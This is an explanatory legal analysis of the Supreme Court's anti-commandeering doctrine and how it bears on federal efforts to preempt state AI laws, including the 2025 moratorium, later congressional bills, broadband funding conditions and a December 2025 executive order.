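# The anti-commandeering doctrine and federal preemption of state AI laws

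## The rule that Congress may not command the states

Congress and the states often make laws on the same subjects, and when those laws conflict, federal law wins. Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law, and Congress can preempt state laws on artificial intelligence much as it has preempted state laws on airlines and medicines. But when a House budget bill in 2025 proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (the moratorium), critics called the proposal unconstitutional under the anti-commandeering rule, which bars Congress from ordering states to pass, keep, refrain from passing or carry out laws. Congress may make a rule for AI companies that overrides the states' rules, but it may not simply instruct state legislatures on how to treat those companies. It can be hard to tell which of the two a real statute does, and the statute's wording is a poor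 guide.

The Supreme Court has inferred the rule by reading several provisions of the Constitution together, since no clause states it. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and this power supports a great deal of federal economic regulation because so much business now crosses state lines. The Supremacy Clause requires judges to apply federal law when it conflicts with state law, but it does not expand the subjects on which Congress may legislate. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. The Court has found that the powers the Constitution gives Congress do not include issuing orders to state governments.

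### Waste, handguns and sports betting

The pioneering case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. United States* (1992). Hospitals, laboratories and power plants all produce low-level radioactive waste, and from 1979 only three sites, in Nevada, Washington and South Carolina, still accepted it. The governors of those states grew tired of storing the whole country's waste and threatened to stop accepting it from other states. In 1985 Congress passed a compromise based largely on a proposal from the National Governors' Association. The three states would keep their sites open to others for seven more years while the other states arranged to dispose of their own waste. Congress included three incentives for the other states to do so.

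One incentive was a surcharge that the three host states could add to waste from outside their regions, rising from $10 to $40 per cubic foot. The Secretary of Energy collected a quarter of it and paid that share to states that met a series of deadlines. Another let the host states double or quadruple the surcharge on waste from a state that missed its deadlines, and eventually refuse the waste. The last and harshest was the "take title" provision, under which a state that could not provide for the disposal of its waste by January 1, 1996 had to take ownership of it at the producer's request and pay for any damage the producer suffered because the state was slow to collect it.

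All nine justices upheld the first two incentives. The payments came with an ordinary spending condition (a requirement that a state must accept in order to receive federal money), which was valid because a state could turn down the money. If a state ignored the access deadlines, the burden fell on private waste producers, whom Congress can regulate, and the state government did not have to do anything. The Court struck down the take-title provision, six to three, because it gave states no such way to decline. A state had to either regulate as Congress directed or take over private companies' waste and liabilities. The majority held that Congress could not make states choose between these duties because it had no power to impose either one by itself.

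Justice O'Connor's majority opinion traced this distinction to the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could for most purposes act only through the states, and it had no good way to make them comply. The Convention considered a plan that would have kept this arrangement, but rejected it in favor of one that let Congress legislate for individuals directly. O'Connor concluded that the Constitution gives Congress power "to regulate individuals, not States", a phrase later cases rely on heavily. New York did not dispute that Congress could have regulated the waste directly and preempted every state rule on the subject.

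Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to the officials who carry out laws. The Brady Act of 1993 required the Attorney General to set up a national system of instant background checks on handgun buyers by November 1998. In the meantime, unless a state had its own permit or instant-check system, the chief law enforcement officer of each locality had to make a reasonable effort to find out, within five business days of a dealer's notice of a sale, whether the buyer could lawfully have the gun. The duty was light, since an officer who discovered an unlawful sale did not have to stop it or even warn the dealer. Two county sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued and won by five votes to four. The government argued that the checks involved no policymaking and that Congress had addressed individual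 officers rather than the state. Justice Scalia's majority opinion rejected both arguments. It also refused to weigh the burden on sheriffs against the value of the checks, because the provision's whole purpose was to direct state officers.

Unlike the radioactive waste law and the Brady Act, which required states or their officers to act, the law at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) prohibited states from acting. The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 (PASPA) made it unlawful for a state to license sports betting or "authorize" it by law, with exceptions for Nevada and a few other states that already allowed some form of it. PASPA did not make sports betting a federal crime. The Attorney General and the sports leagues could sue to stop a state from legalizing it, but states remained responsible for policing bookmakers,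 and nearly all of them then banned sports betting under their own criminal laws. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that PASPA would cost the federal government nothing.

New Jersey passed a law in 2012 to allow betting in Atlantic City and at racetracks. The leagues sued and won. During that litigation, the federal government told the Supreme Court that New Jersey was free to repeal its old prohibitions "in whole or in part", and in 2014 the legislature repealed them for adults at casinos and racetracks. The lower courts ruled against the state again. They held that PASPA did not commandeer the states because it did not command them to take any affirmative action. Justice Alito's majority opinion called the distinction between commanding and forbidding "empty". Alito imagined Congress ordering the states with legal betting to ban it and the remaining states to keep their bans, and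 wrote that the first order would intrude on a state no more deeply than the second.

Counts of the vote in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* differ. SCOTUSblog's case page lists the judgment as 6–3. A 2018 note by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented New Jersey, lists the commandeering holding as 7–2 because Justice Breyer joined that part of the opinion. He disagreed only about how much of the rest of PASPA should be struck down along with the invalid part.

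### Why the Court keeps to the rule

Alito's opinion gave three reasons for the rule. It protects liberty, keeps politicians accountable, and stops Congress from passing the cost of regulation to the states. The liberty argument is that the Constitution divides power between the federal and state governments to lower the risk that either will abuse it. If Congress could direct state legislatures, it would control the states' power as well as its own.

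Justice White's dissent in *New York*, joined by Justices Blackmun and Stevens, challenged this reasoning. He argued that the states were hardly victims, because their governors had worked out the bargain and asked Congress to ratify it instead of taking over waste disposal itself. A New York official had testified for the bargain, and New York had gone on sending its waste to other states under the extension. White thought the state should not escape the penalty clause, and he saw nothing in federalism to stop Congress from acting as referee when one state tries to push its burdens onto another.

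O'Connor replied that the division of power exists for the benefit of individuals, so state officials cannot sign it away, just as a President's signature cannot validate a law that invades the President's own powers. Officials at both levels may also have selfish reasons to agree. Choosing the site of a radioactive waste dump is unpopular, so a member of Congress would rather leave the choice to the states, and a governor would rather be able to say that Congress forced it. This is a good answer on consent, but it does less to address White's practical worry that the rule forbids a mild measure the states had asked for and permits a complete federal takeover they had wanted to avoid. The majority accepted that result because voters can see when Congress takes over a subject.

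This accountability argument applies to PASPA as well. A New Jersey voter who objected to the betting ban would have found it in New Jersey's criminal code, and might have blamed legislators in Trenton who had already tried to repeal it. The argument from cost is that Congress has some reason to ask whether a program is worth the money when it has to fund the program itself, but loses that reason when states do the enforcing. This argument is weaker against a federal law that orders states not to regulate an industry, since a state spends nothing by not enforcing. The holding in *Murphy* covers such orders anyway, because it depends on Congress giving the order and not on what it costs a state to obey.

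The dissenters in *Printz* made a more textual objection. The Constitution lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers. Justice Stevens reasoned that Congress may regulate handgun sales and that temporarily enlisting sheriffs is a means of doing so. Scalia answered that a law that violates state sovereignty is not a "proper" one. He was assuming the principle that the dissenters disputed, so the decision has to rest on the majority's reading of history, constitutional structure and precedent. The majority found that the practice of the early Congresses tended to count against a power to command state officers, but it did not treat that evidence as conclusive.

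### Preemption and the two-part test

The leagues and the federal government also argued that PASPA's ban on state authorization was simply preemption. Of their defenses, this one matters most for AI. To answer it, the Court had to explain what preemption is.

Courts distinguish three kinds of preemption. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law. When Congress lifted most federal controls on airlines in 1978, it barred states from enacting or enforcing any law relating to an airline's rates, routes or services, so that they would not bring the controls back. Field preemption occurs when federal law occupies a whole subject and excludes all state rules, even those that match the federal ones. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that federal law on the registration of foreign nationals does this. Conflict preemption occurs when a state law clashes with a federal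 one. For example, federal law forbids makers of generic drugs to alter the label approved by the Food and Drug Administration, so the Court held in 2013 that a state's injury law was preempted because it in effect required a manufacturer to add warnings to such a label.

Alito found that all three kinds of preemption work the same way. Congress imposes duties or confers rights on private parties, a state law conflicts with the federal law, and the federal law takes precedence. Congress does not order state legislatures to do anything. The state law may even stay on the books, though judges decline to apply it. Federal law does bind state judges, but the Supremacy Clause itself requires that, as the majority in *New York* had explained.

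In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court set out the presumption against preemption, under which judges assume that Congress did not mean to displace state law on subjects that states have traditionally regulated, such as health and safety, unless that purpose is clear. The presumption helps states most when a federal statute is silent about state law. The Court has been less protective when a statute contains an express preemption clause. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it applied no presumption and looked to the clause's plain wording. O'Connor's 1992 opinion on the radioactive waste law showed caution similar to the *Rice* presumption. The law provided that each state "shall be responsible" for disposal, but she declined to treat that sentence as a command because it could be read as an introduction to the incentives.

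Under *Murphy*, a valid preemption provision must meet two requirements. First, it must rest on a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and the Supremacy Clause does not grant such a power. Second, it must be best read as regulating private actors rather than states.

PASPA's ban on state authorization failed the second requirement. One way to apply that requirement is to ask whether any private person could violate the federal provision or claim a right under it. A bookmaker who opened a shop in Atlantic City, with or without the state's permission, did not violate the ban, because only a state could, and had no federal right to open the shop. A neighboring section of PASPA did restrict private operators, but only those acting under a state law that allowed betting. The majority struck that section down with the rest, since by itself it would have made betting a federal offense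 only where a state's voters had approved it.

The federal ban on marijuana applies to people rather than to states. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, anyone who grows or sells the drug, except as the act allows, commits a federal crime even if state law permits it. Many states have legalized marijuana under their own laws, but federal agents can still arrest people there. Congress cannot require those states to restore their old bans, and after *Printz* it cannot require their police to enforce the federal one. If Congress had written PASPA as a similar federal ban on taking bets, New Jersey's repeal would have helped its casinos very little.

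The marijuana ban is an easy case because it is plainly addressed to people. The airline statute is harder because it provides that no state "shall enact or enforce" certain laws, which looks like an order that the rule forbids. Alito warned against being misled by this phrasing. His opinion explains that, in substance, the clause gives airlines a federal right to do business "subject only to certain (federal) constraints". *Murphy* leaves open how substantial those constraints have to be. The airline clause was part of a federal scheme for an industry that Congress had regulated for decades. It is less certain whether Congress could give the same kind of freedom to an industry for which it has written few rules or none, and the dispute over AI legislation depends largely on that question.

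### What Congress may still do

Congress can regulate people and companies directly. Alito ended the majority opinion by noting that Congress could do so for sports betting, and that each state is free to act if Congress does not. Justice Thomas, who joined the opinion, doubted that this power covers betting that never crosses a state line. That limit would seldom matter for AI services sold across the country.

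Congress can also let states choose between regulating to federal standards and having federal regulation preempt their laws. The Court approved this arrangement in a 1981 case about surface coal mining. A state could run a program that met the federal standards or leave the whole burden of regulating the mines to the federal government. The Clean Water Act and the Occupational Safety and Health Act follow the same pattern. Unlike the take-title provision, this choice is lawful because a state that declines to regulate has nothing further to do.

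Finally, Congress can pass laws that bind states and private parties alike. In 2000 the Court upheld limits on disclosing personal information from driver's license records because they applied equally to state agencies and to private businesses that held the data. It relied on the same idea in *Haaland v. Brackeen*, decided 7–2 on June 15, 2023 (Ballotpedia, *Haaland v. Brackeen*). That case concerned the Indian Child Welfare Act, a federal statute that requires anyone seeking to remove a Native American child from a family against the parents' will to first make "active efforts" to keep the family together. Texas and other challengers argued that this conscripted state child-welfare agencies. Justia's summary of *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) explains that the duty falls on "any party" who starts such a proceeding, whether a private individual or an agency. A summary by the Federalist Society,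 a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, adds that if a private party can meet a requirement, doing so does not take sovereign power.

*Anticommandeering & Indian Affairs Legislation* (2025) recounts that Justice Jackson asked at the hearing whether such a recent doctrine should apply at all in a field the federal government had long controlled. The majority opinion did not address the question. The decision is useful for AI because of how it treats laws that apply to everyone. Under the same reasoning, a federal safety rule for all users of a certain kind of AI system could bind a state welfare agency as well as a bank.

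## Federal statutes that would block state AI laws

### The moratorium's text and defeat

The moratorium took up a few paragraphs of a very long budget bill. The *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reprints the version the House passed, which barred states and their political subdivisions, including cities, from enforcing for ten years any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The ban applied to existing laws as well as new ones.

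The definitions made the moratorium even broader. According to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the free-market think tank R Street, an AI system meant any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system meant any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, the Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman (2025) thought this would cover a city's formula for deciding which buildings to inspect first.

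The exceptions were narrower than they seemed. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. They could also enforce general laws that treated AI like other technology with comparable functions, and provisions that carried criminal penalties. But they could not write AI-specific civil rules on design, documentation or liability. Goodman noted that the idea grew out of a more modest "learning period" proposal by Adam Thierer of R Street, which would have let states require transparency from companies deploying AI.

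The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025. In the Senate, the moratorium had to comply with the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with little bearing on the budget out of budget reconciliation bills. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* explains that senators rewrote the provision to satisfy the rule by tying the ban to federal broadband money. Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed on a five-year version that left some room for state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, quotes her as saying that the provision could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own child-safety and privacy laws before blocking the states'. On July 1, 2025,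 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium.

That count exaggerates the opposition to preemption itself. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision, so even Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. Blackburn was willing to preempt state laws, but only after Congress had passed a replacement, which the moratorium did not provide. The constitutional objection had circulated for weeks, but Blackburn did not include it in her stated reasons. Since the moratorium never became law, no court ruled on it.

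### Whether the moratorium was a command

Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) sets out the fullest version of the commandeering argument. It argues that Congress may not forbid states to legislate, and that the moratorium, which forbade states to enforce their laws, was an order to the states because it gave private parties no federal rights or duties. The Tenth Amendment does not allow such orders, however good the reasons for them.

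After *Murphy*, nobody disputes that Congress cannot order a state to enact a law or to refrain from enacting one. But ordinary preemption also prevents states from applying laws they would like to apply, so the dispute is over which federal statutes count as such orders.

The moratorium would have restricted states' power to "enforce" AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) pointed out that states could still have passed such laws, though few would have bothered to pass laws they could not use. In this respect the moratorium resembled ordinary preemption, whereas PASPA restricted legislating itself. This difference matters only a little, because it does not settle whether the moratorium was constitutional. *Printz* and *Murphy* extended the anti-commandeering rule to enforcement and to prohibitions, so a ban on enforcement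 can still violate it. However, the Airline Deregulation Act uses almost the same words as the moratorium, and *Murphy* treated that act as valid.

Goodman also questioned whether Congress had the power to act at all. If Tennessee regulates educational software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools, it is hard to see any interstate commerce. The objection has some force against the committee's first draft, but the House added the words "entered into interstate commerce", which probably exclude purely local cases. The Supreme Court has also read the commerce power broadly. In 2005 it let Congress ban homegrown marijuana for personal use because such growing, taken together, affects the national market.

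The remaining claim is that the moratorium gave private parties nothing. Just Security argues that the airline statute passed the test because it belonged to a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, so judges could fairly read its ban on state rules as a right for airlines. No such scheme exists for AI in private markets. A federal right also has to be more than a by-product of a ban on states. Almost any such ban benefits somebody, so without this condition the distinction between preemption and commandeering would disappear.

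Jared Riggs, then a Yale law student, disagreed with nearly all of this in *Moratoria After Murphy*. Riggs thought Congress should not broadly preempt state AI laws without setting a federal standard, but that it had the power to do so. No Supreme Court decision has struck down an express preemption clause because too little federal regulation came with it. *Murphy* allows preemption by a law that confers rights on private actors, and Congress can confer a right without writing a body of rules. Riggs's examples were the First Amendment and the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. Neither is a close match, because the First Amendment does not depend on any power of Congress and the 1866 act drew on the Thirteenth Amendment rather than the Commerce Clause. Riggs also observed that courts already strike down some burdensome state laws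 under the dormant Commerce Clause where Congress has enacted nothing, and inferred that Congress could do the same by statute.

Riggs argued more convincingly that a federal regulatory scheme would not make a real command to the states constitutional. Federal law already regulated gun sales heavily when Congress passed the Brady Act, and the Supreme Court still struck down the Act's order to sheriffs. Riggs then considered a valid statute that sets federal labeling duties for drugs and preempts state ones, and supposed that Congress later repeals the duties but keeps the preemption. It would be strange, Riggs argued, if the preemption clause then became a command to the states when it had not been one before. I think a critic could accept this result, however. If a court could read the clause as a rule about drug makers only because of the federal duties, it might well read the same words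 differently after their repeal.

The history of the airline statute supports both sides. Congress removed both state and federal rules on fares, much as the moratorium would have left AI with neither. But the federal government continued to regulate airline safety and kept its power to act against airlines' unfair and deceptive practices.

Riggs used the same statute to work out what kind of right a ban on state laws confers. The statute gives airlines a right not to be subject to one kind of state law, but it doesn't let them do whatever they like with their fares. A state can probably still punish an airline that charges passengers different fares based on race, and can certainly hold it to its contracts. The moratorium would likewise have given people a right not to be subject to state laws regulating AI.

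The problem with this reply is that it seems to work for any statute. Congress could have recast PASPA as everyone's right not to live under state laws that authorize sports betting, and careful drafting would then be enough to avoid *Murphy*. One possible answer is to compare how the two laws affect private people. PASPA kept New Jersey's criminal ban in place, so a bookmaker in Atlantic City could not have used the recast right. The moratorium would have lifted restrictions. A company that a state sued under an AI law could have raised the moratorium as a defense, and no state would have had to police anyone on Congress's behalf.

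This distinction preserves *Murphy*'s result and is consistent with much of its reasoning. Both orders that Alito imagined would have left private people subject to a state prohibition that Congress wanted. The moratorium's exceptions also fit the distinction, since they let states keep enforcing laws that made AI easier to deploy. But the opinion does not draw this distinction, and it states the rule against orders to legislatures without an exception for orders that deregulate. Restricting one person also often protects another. Suspending a law that requires employers to tell job applicants about automated screening frees employers from that duty and leaves applicants uninformed. Those applicants might well blame a state legislature that could no longer help them, which is the confusion about responsibility that the rule is supposed to prevent.

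Riggs's reading still seems more likely to prevail because it explains the airline statute without requiring judges to decide how much federal regulation is enough. But the Court would reach the opposite result if it treated Alito's phrase "certain (federal) constraints" as a condition of valid preemption, and not just as a description of the airline industry. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Just Security accepts that Congress could meet the rule by creating an explicit right to engage in an activity, and Riggs advised Congress to declare people immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a given date. If redrafting a sentence in this way would have answered the objection, the objection depends heavily on phrasing, which Alito warned judges not to be misled by.

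### Three harder cases

Unlike the House's moratorium, the one Riggs had in mind would stop only new laws. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then imposes the freeze, and Montana afterwards passes the same ban. The freeze would block Montana's ban but leave California's in force, so it is hard to name any conduct that federal law protects. Riggs's answer was that everyone has the same right not to be subject to state AI laws passed after a certain date. That answer covers new restrictions but not changes to old ones. If California wanted to narrow its essay ban and the freeze prevented it, Congress would be forcing the state to keep a restriction it no longer wanted, just as PASPA did to New Jersey. To avoid this problem, a freeze would have to let states repeal and loosen their laws.

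The commandeering argument is strongest when a federal ban covers a state's own purchase and use of AI. Goodman's example was a Texas bill that would require state agencies to tell Texans when they are dealing with an AI system, which the moratorium appeared to block. Blocking it would free no company from a restriction and would only override the instructions a state gives its own staff. *Haaland v. Brackeen* would not help Congress, because this ban would apply only to governments. A vendor might claim a right to sell software to the state free of special AI conditions. But a customer who insists on certain terms is not regulating the seller in the ordinary sense. The Supreme Court recognized this difference in 1993, when it held that federal labor law did not stop a Massachusetts agency from setting labor terms for a harbor cleanup it was paying for. A court could strike down this part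 of a moratorium and leave the rest.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is the closest precedent. It barred states for three years from taxing internet access and from imposing taxes that singled out electronic commerce. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. States that already taxed internet access could continue until 2020, so for two decades the act blocked only new taxes on internet access.

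Goodman considered the tax ban a poor precedent for the AI moratorium. She argued that taxes are a well-defined kind of regulation, that there was a strong case for treating online sales as interstate, and that three years is a plausible period for learning, whereas ten is "virtually forever in AI time". These are good policy reasons to prefer the older law, and the interstate point bears on Congress's power. They matter less to commandeering, since a grant of rights does not become an order to states because it is broad or lasts a long time. Goodman also reported that some scholars think *Murphy* would invalidate even this kind of tax ban. Anyone who believes that preemption needs a federal regulatory scheme should probably agree, because the act did not replace the state taxes with a federal one. On Riggs's theory, the act is easy to uphold because it gives customers a federal right not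 to pay certain state taxes. A court would have to be quite sure that preemption requires a federal scheme before striking down such an old and familiar law on that ground.

### The proposals since the moratorium

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, seeking to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. House members opposed the addition in a November 26 letter to the leaders of both chambers, published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025). Republican leaders soon dropped the idea. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, describing the two sides as "kind of dug in". The act Congress passed in December dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December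 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that divided AI regulation between the federal government and the states. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and states could not regulate AI development, which the White House considered "inherently interstate". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and would still decide where data centers go and how they use AI themselves. Leaving states' own use of AI alone removes the strongest commandeering objection. The framework also called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and how easily a statute based on the framework could be defended would depend on what that standard required of companies.

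Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that paired preemption with federal safety rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but spared laws on how people use and deploy them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced AI so far, but judged that as written its preemption would do more harm than its safety rules would do good. Under *Murphy*, the draft was on much safer constitutional ground than the moratorium, because it would have imposed federal duties on companies.

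In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets. A savings clause, which lists the state laws the bill would leave in force, covers general laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and states' own procurement and use of AI.

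This clause is far easier to defend than the moratorium, even though the word "adopt" makes it sound more like a command, because the bill would itself regulate companies in the same three areas. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. Larger developers would also undergo annual audits, and the very largest would have to retain a federally licensed outside organization to continuously assess their safety measures. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could sue under the act if they opted in, and because participation would be voluntary, *Printz* is no obstacle.

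The preemption clause covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. Small developers would therefore face neither state nor federal rules on catastrophic risk, so for them an otherwise ordinary preemption statute would act as a moratorium. The effect on existing state laws depends on what "new" obligations means. If it means obligations that states impose after the act passes, the clause would freeze state law as it stands, and SB 53, in force since January 2026, would survive. The sponsors' list of targets implies that they meant obligations beyond the federal ones.

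By the end of the year the bills had moved away from displacing stricter state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals on December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan released in November without Obernolte's name on it, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and one Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stricter state laws. Trahan's revision uses floor preemption, which displaces only state laws weaker than the federal rule. None had become law, and any that Congress does not pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. If one does pass, a commandeering challenge would have little basis, since the federal rules would bind AI companies directly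 and states could keep enforcing stricter laws.

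## Funding conditions and executive action against state AI laws

Congress can also discourage state AI laws by offering states money not to enforce them. Like the payments in *New York*, such an offer does not violate the anti-commandeering rule, because a state can refuse the money and keep its law. The states' protection then depends on whether they can realistically refuse and whether Congress itself set the terms.

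### When an offer becomes a command

The leading case on funding conditions is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress wanted a national drinking age of 21, so it directed the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from any state that let younger people buy alcohol. South Dakota allowed nineteen-year-olds to buy weak beer. It argued that the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition and left much of alcohol policy to the states, barred Congress from setting a drinking age. The Supreme Court ruled against the state 7–2 without deciding that question, because Congress had only offered states money on a condition they could refuse.

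Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion set five tests for a spending condition. The spending must serve the general welfare, a question on which judges largely defer to Congress. Congress must state the condition clearly enough that a state knows what it is accepting. The condition must relate to the purpose of the federal program. A uniform drinking age related to highway safety because young people were driving across state lines to drink. No other part of the Constitution may forbid the condition. Finally, the offer must not pressure a state so heavily that it amounts to compulsion.

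Rehnquist read the test about other parts of the Constitution to mean only that Congress may not pay a state to do something unconstitutional, such as inflicting cruel punishments. On that reading, the test does not bring back the anti-commandeering rule, because a state violates nobody's constitutional rights by leaving an AI law unenforced. So even if Congress may not order a ten-year pause under *Murphy*, it may still be able to offer states money to agree to one.

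The Court first found a funding condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act extended Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for poor people, to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty line. A state that declined the expansion risked losing its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. Seven justices, in two separate opinions, found this unconstitutional, and Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". Roberts also objected that states had organized their budgets around Medicaid for decades, and that Congress was using that dependence to push them into what he considered a new program. The Court left the expansion in place but let states decline it without losing their old funding.

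South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget, while federal Medicaid money made up more than 10 percent of the average state's budget. The Court has never said how large a loss between those two figures turns pressure into compulsion.

BEAD, the federal broadband program, falls near the bottom of that range for California. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) puts the state's award at $1.42 billion. California's budget for 2025–26 was about $320 billion, so the award equals roughly 0.44 percent of one year's spending, and the state will spend it over several years. The share is larger in small rural states. West Virginia has less than a twentieth of California's population but received an allocation of about $1.2 billion, several percent of a year's budget. Even there, losing a single construction grant would do much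 less damage than losing a permanent health program.

### The Senate's broadband offer

When senators rewrote the moratorium in June 2025, they added $500 million to BEAD and made states' access to broadband money depend on pausing their AI laws. Ted Cruz said the condition applied only to states seeking a share of the new $500 million, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that it applied to the whole program of about $42.5 billion. An early draft covered any state to which the government committed BEAD funds after the bill became law. The Commerce Department had just told states to redo their broadband plans, so critics feared that the department could cancel an earlier commitment and reissue it with the AI condition attached. In late June, the Senate parliamentarian asked Cruz to rewrite the provision, and later text tied the condition more clearly to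 the new money.

On Cruz's reading, the offer would probably have survived a challenge. An equal split of $500 million among the 56 eligible states and territories comes to about $9 million each, which no court would call coercive. A state would also have known the condition before applying. The condition's relation to the program's purpose is less obvious. The new money could pay for AI infrastructure, which is a general connection to AI, but a law on automated hiring or political deepfakes has little to do with laying cable. Justice O'Connor dissented in *Dole* because she thought the link between highway construction and the drinking age was too loose. But the majority accepted that link, and the Court has never struck down a condition on this ground alone.

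Cantwell's reading would have made the provision much harder to defend. Congress created BEAD in 2021 without mentioning AI, and states spent years planning on those terms. Roberts wrote in *NFIB* that Congress may not surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted a program. A state also cannot make a clear choice if senators on the committee that wrote the condition disagree about which money it covers. A coercion claim based only on the amount of money, though, would have been weak for most states.

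### What the December 2025 order can do by itself

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. The order does not declare any state law void, and it could not. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws. An executive order directs the executive branch and binds anyone else only if the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority during the Korean War.

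A federal agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it power to make binding rules on the subject and it follows the required procedure. In 1982, for example, the Supreme Court held that a federal banking agency's rule on mortgages displaced California's. Since 2024, when the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, judges have decided for themselves how much authority Congress granted an agency. The anti-commandeering rule adds little to these limits, because a binding federal rule for AI companies regulates private parties, as *Murphy* requires, whether Congress or an agency writes it.

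Most of the order therefore directs agencies to use powers they already have, or may have. The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and did so in January 2026. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. A lawsuit does not command a state to do anything, since a judge must first find the law invalid. The Justice Department joined Elon Musk's xAI in challenging Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the act before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

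The Secretary of Commerce had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The order defines these only as laws that conflict with its policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The broadband condition and the deadline for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) both depend on the list, though being listed would not invalidate a law. Commerce does not appear to have published the list. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's federal moves, dated November 29, covers the order, the White House's legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but does not mention a list.

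### Broadband money and other grants

The order's main financial threat concerns BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left after states have paid for their networks. It directs Commerce to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) puts the remainder at roughly $21 billion, about half the program. Arielle Roth, who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, credits the savings to the administration's decision to favor the cheapest technology over fiber.

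NTIA missed the March deadline for the notice. Roth told lawmakers at a House hearing on June 30 that the agency had made "no final decision" on the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September, NTIA set aside part of the $21 billion for a new round of construction and postponed guidance on other uses. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators from both parties and one independent were still asking for that guidance at the end of the month.

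The six were three Democrats, two Republicans and Angus King of Maine, an independent. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reports that by November 12, NTIA had sent states lists of locations that might qualify for the construction round. So far the delay has affected every state, whether or not it regulates AI, and there is no sign that any state has lost BEAD money because of its AI laws.

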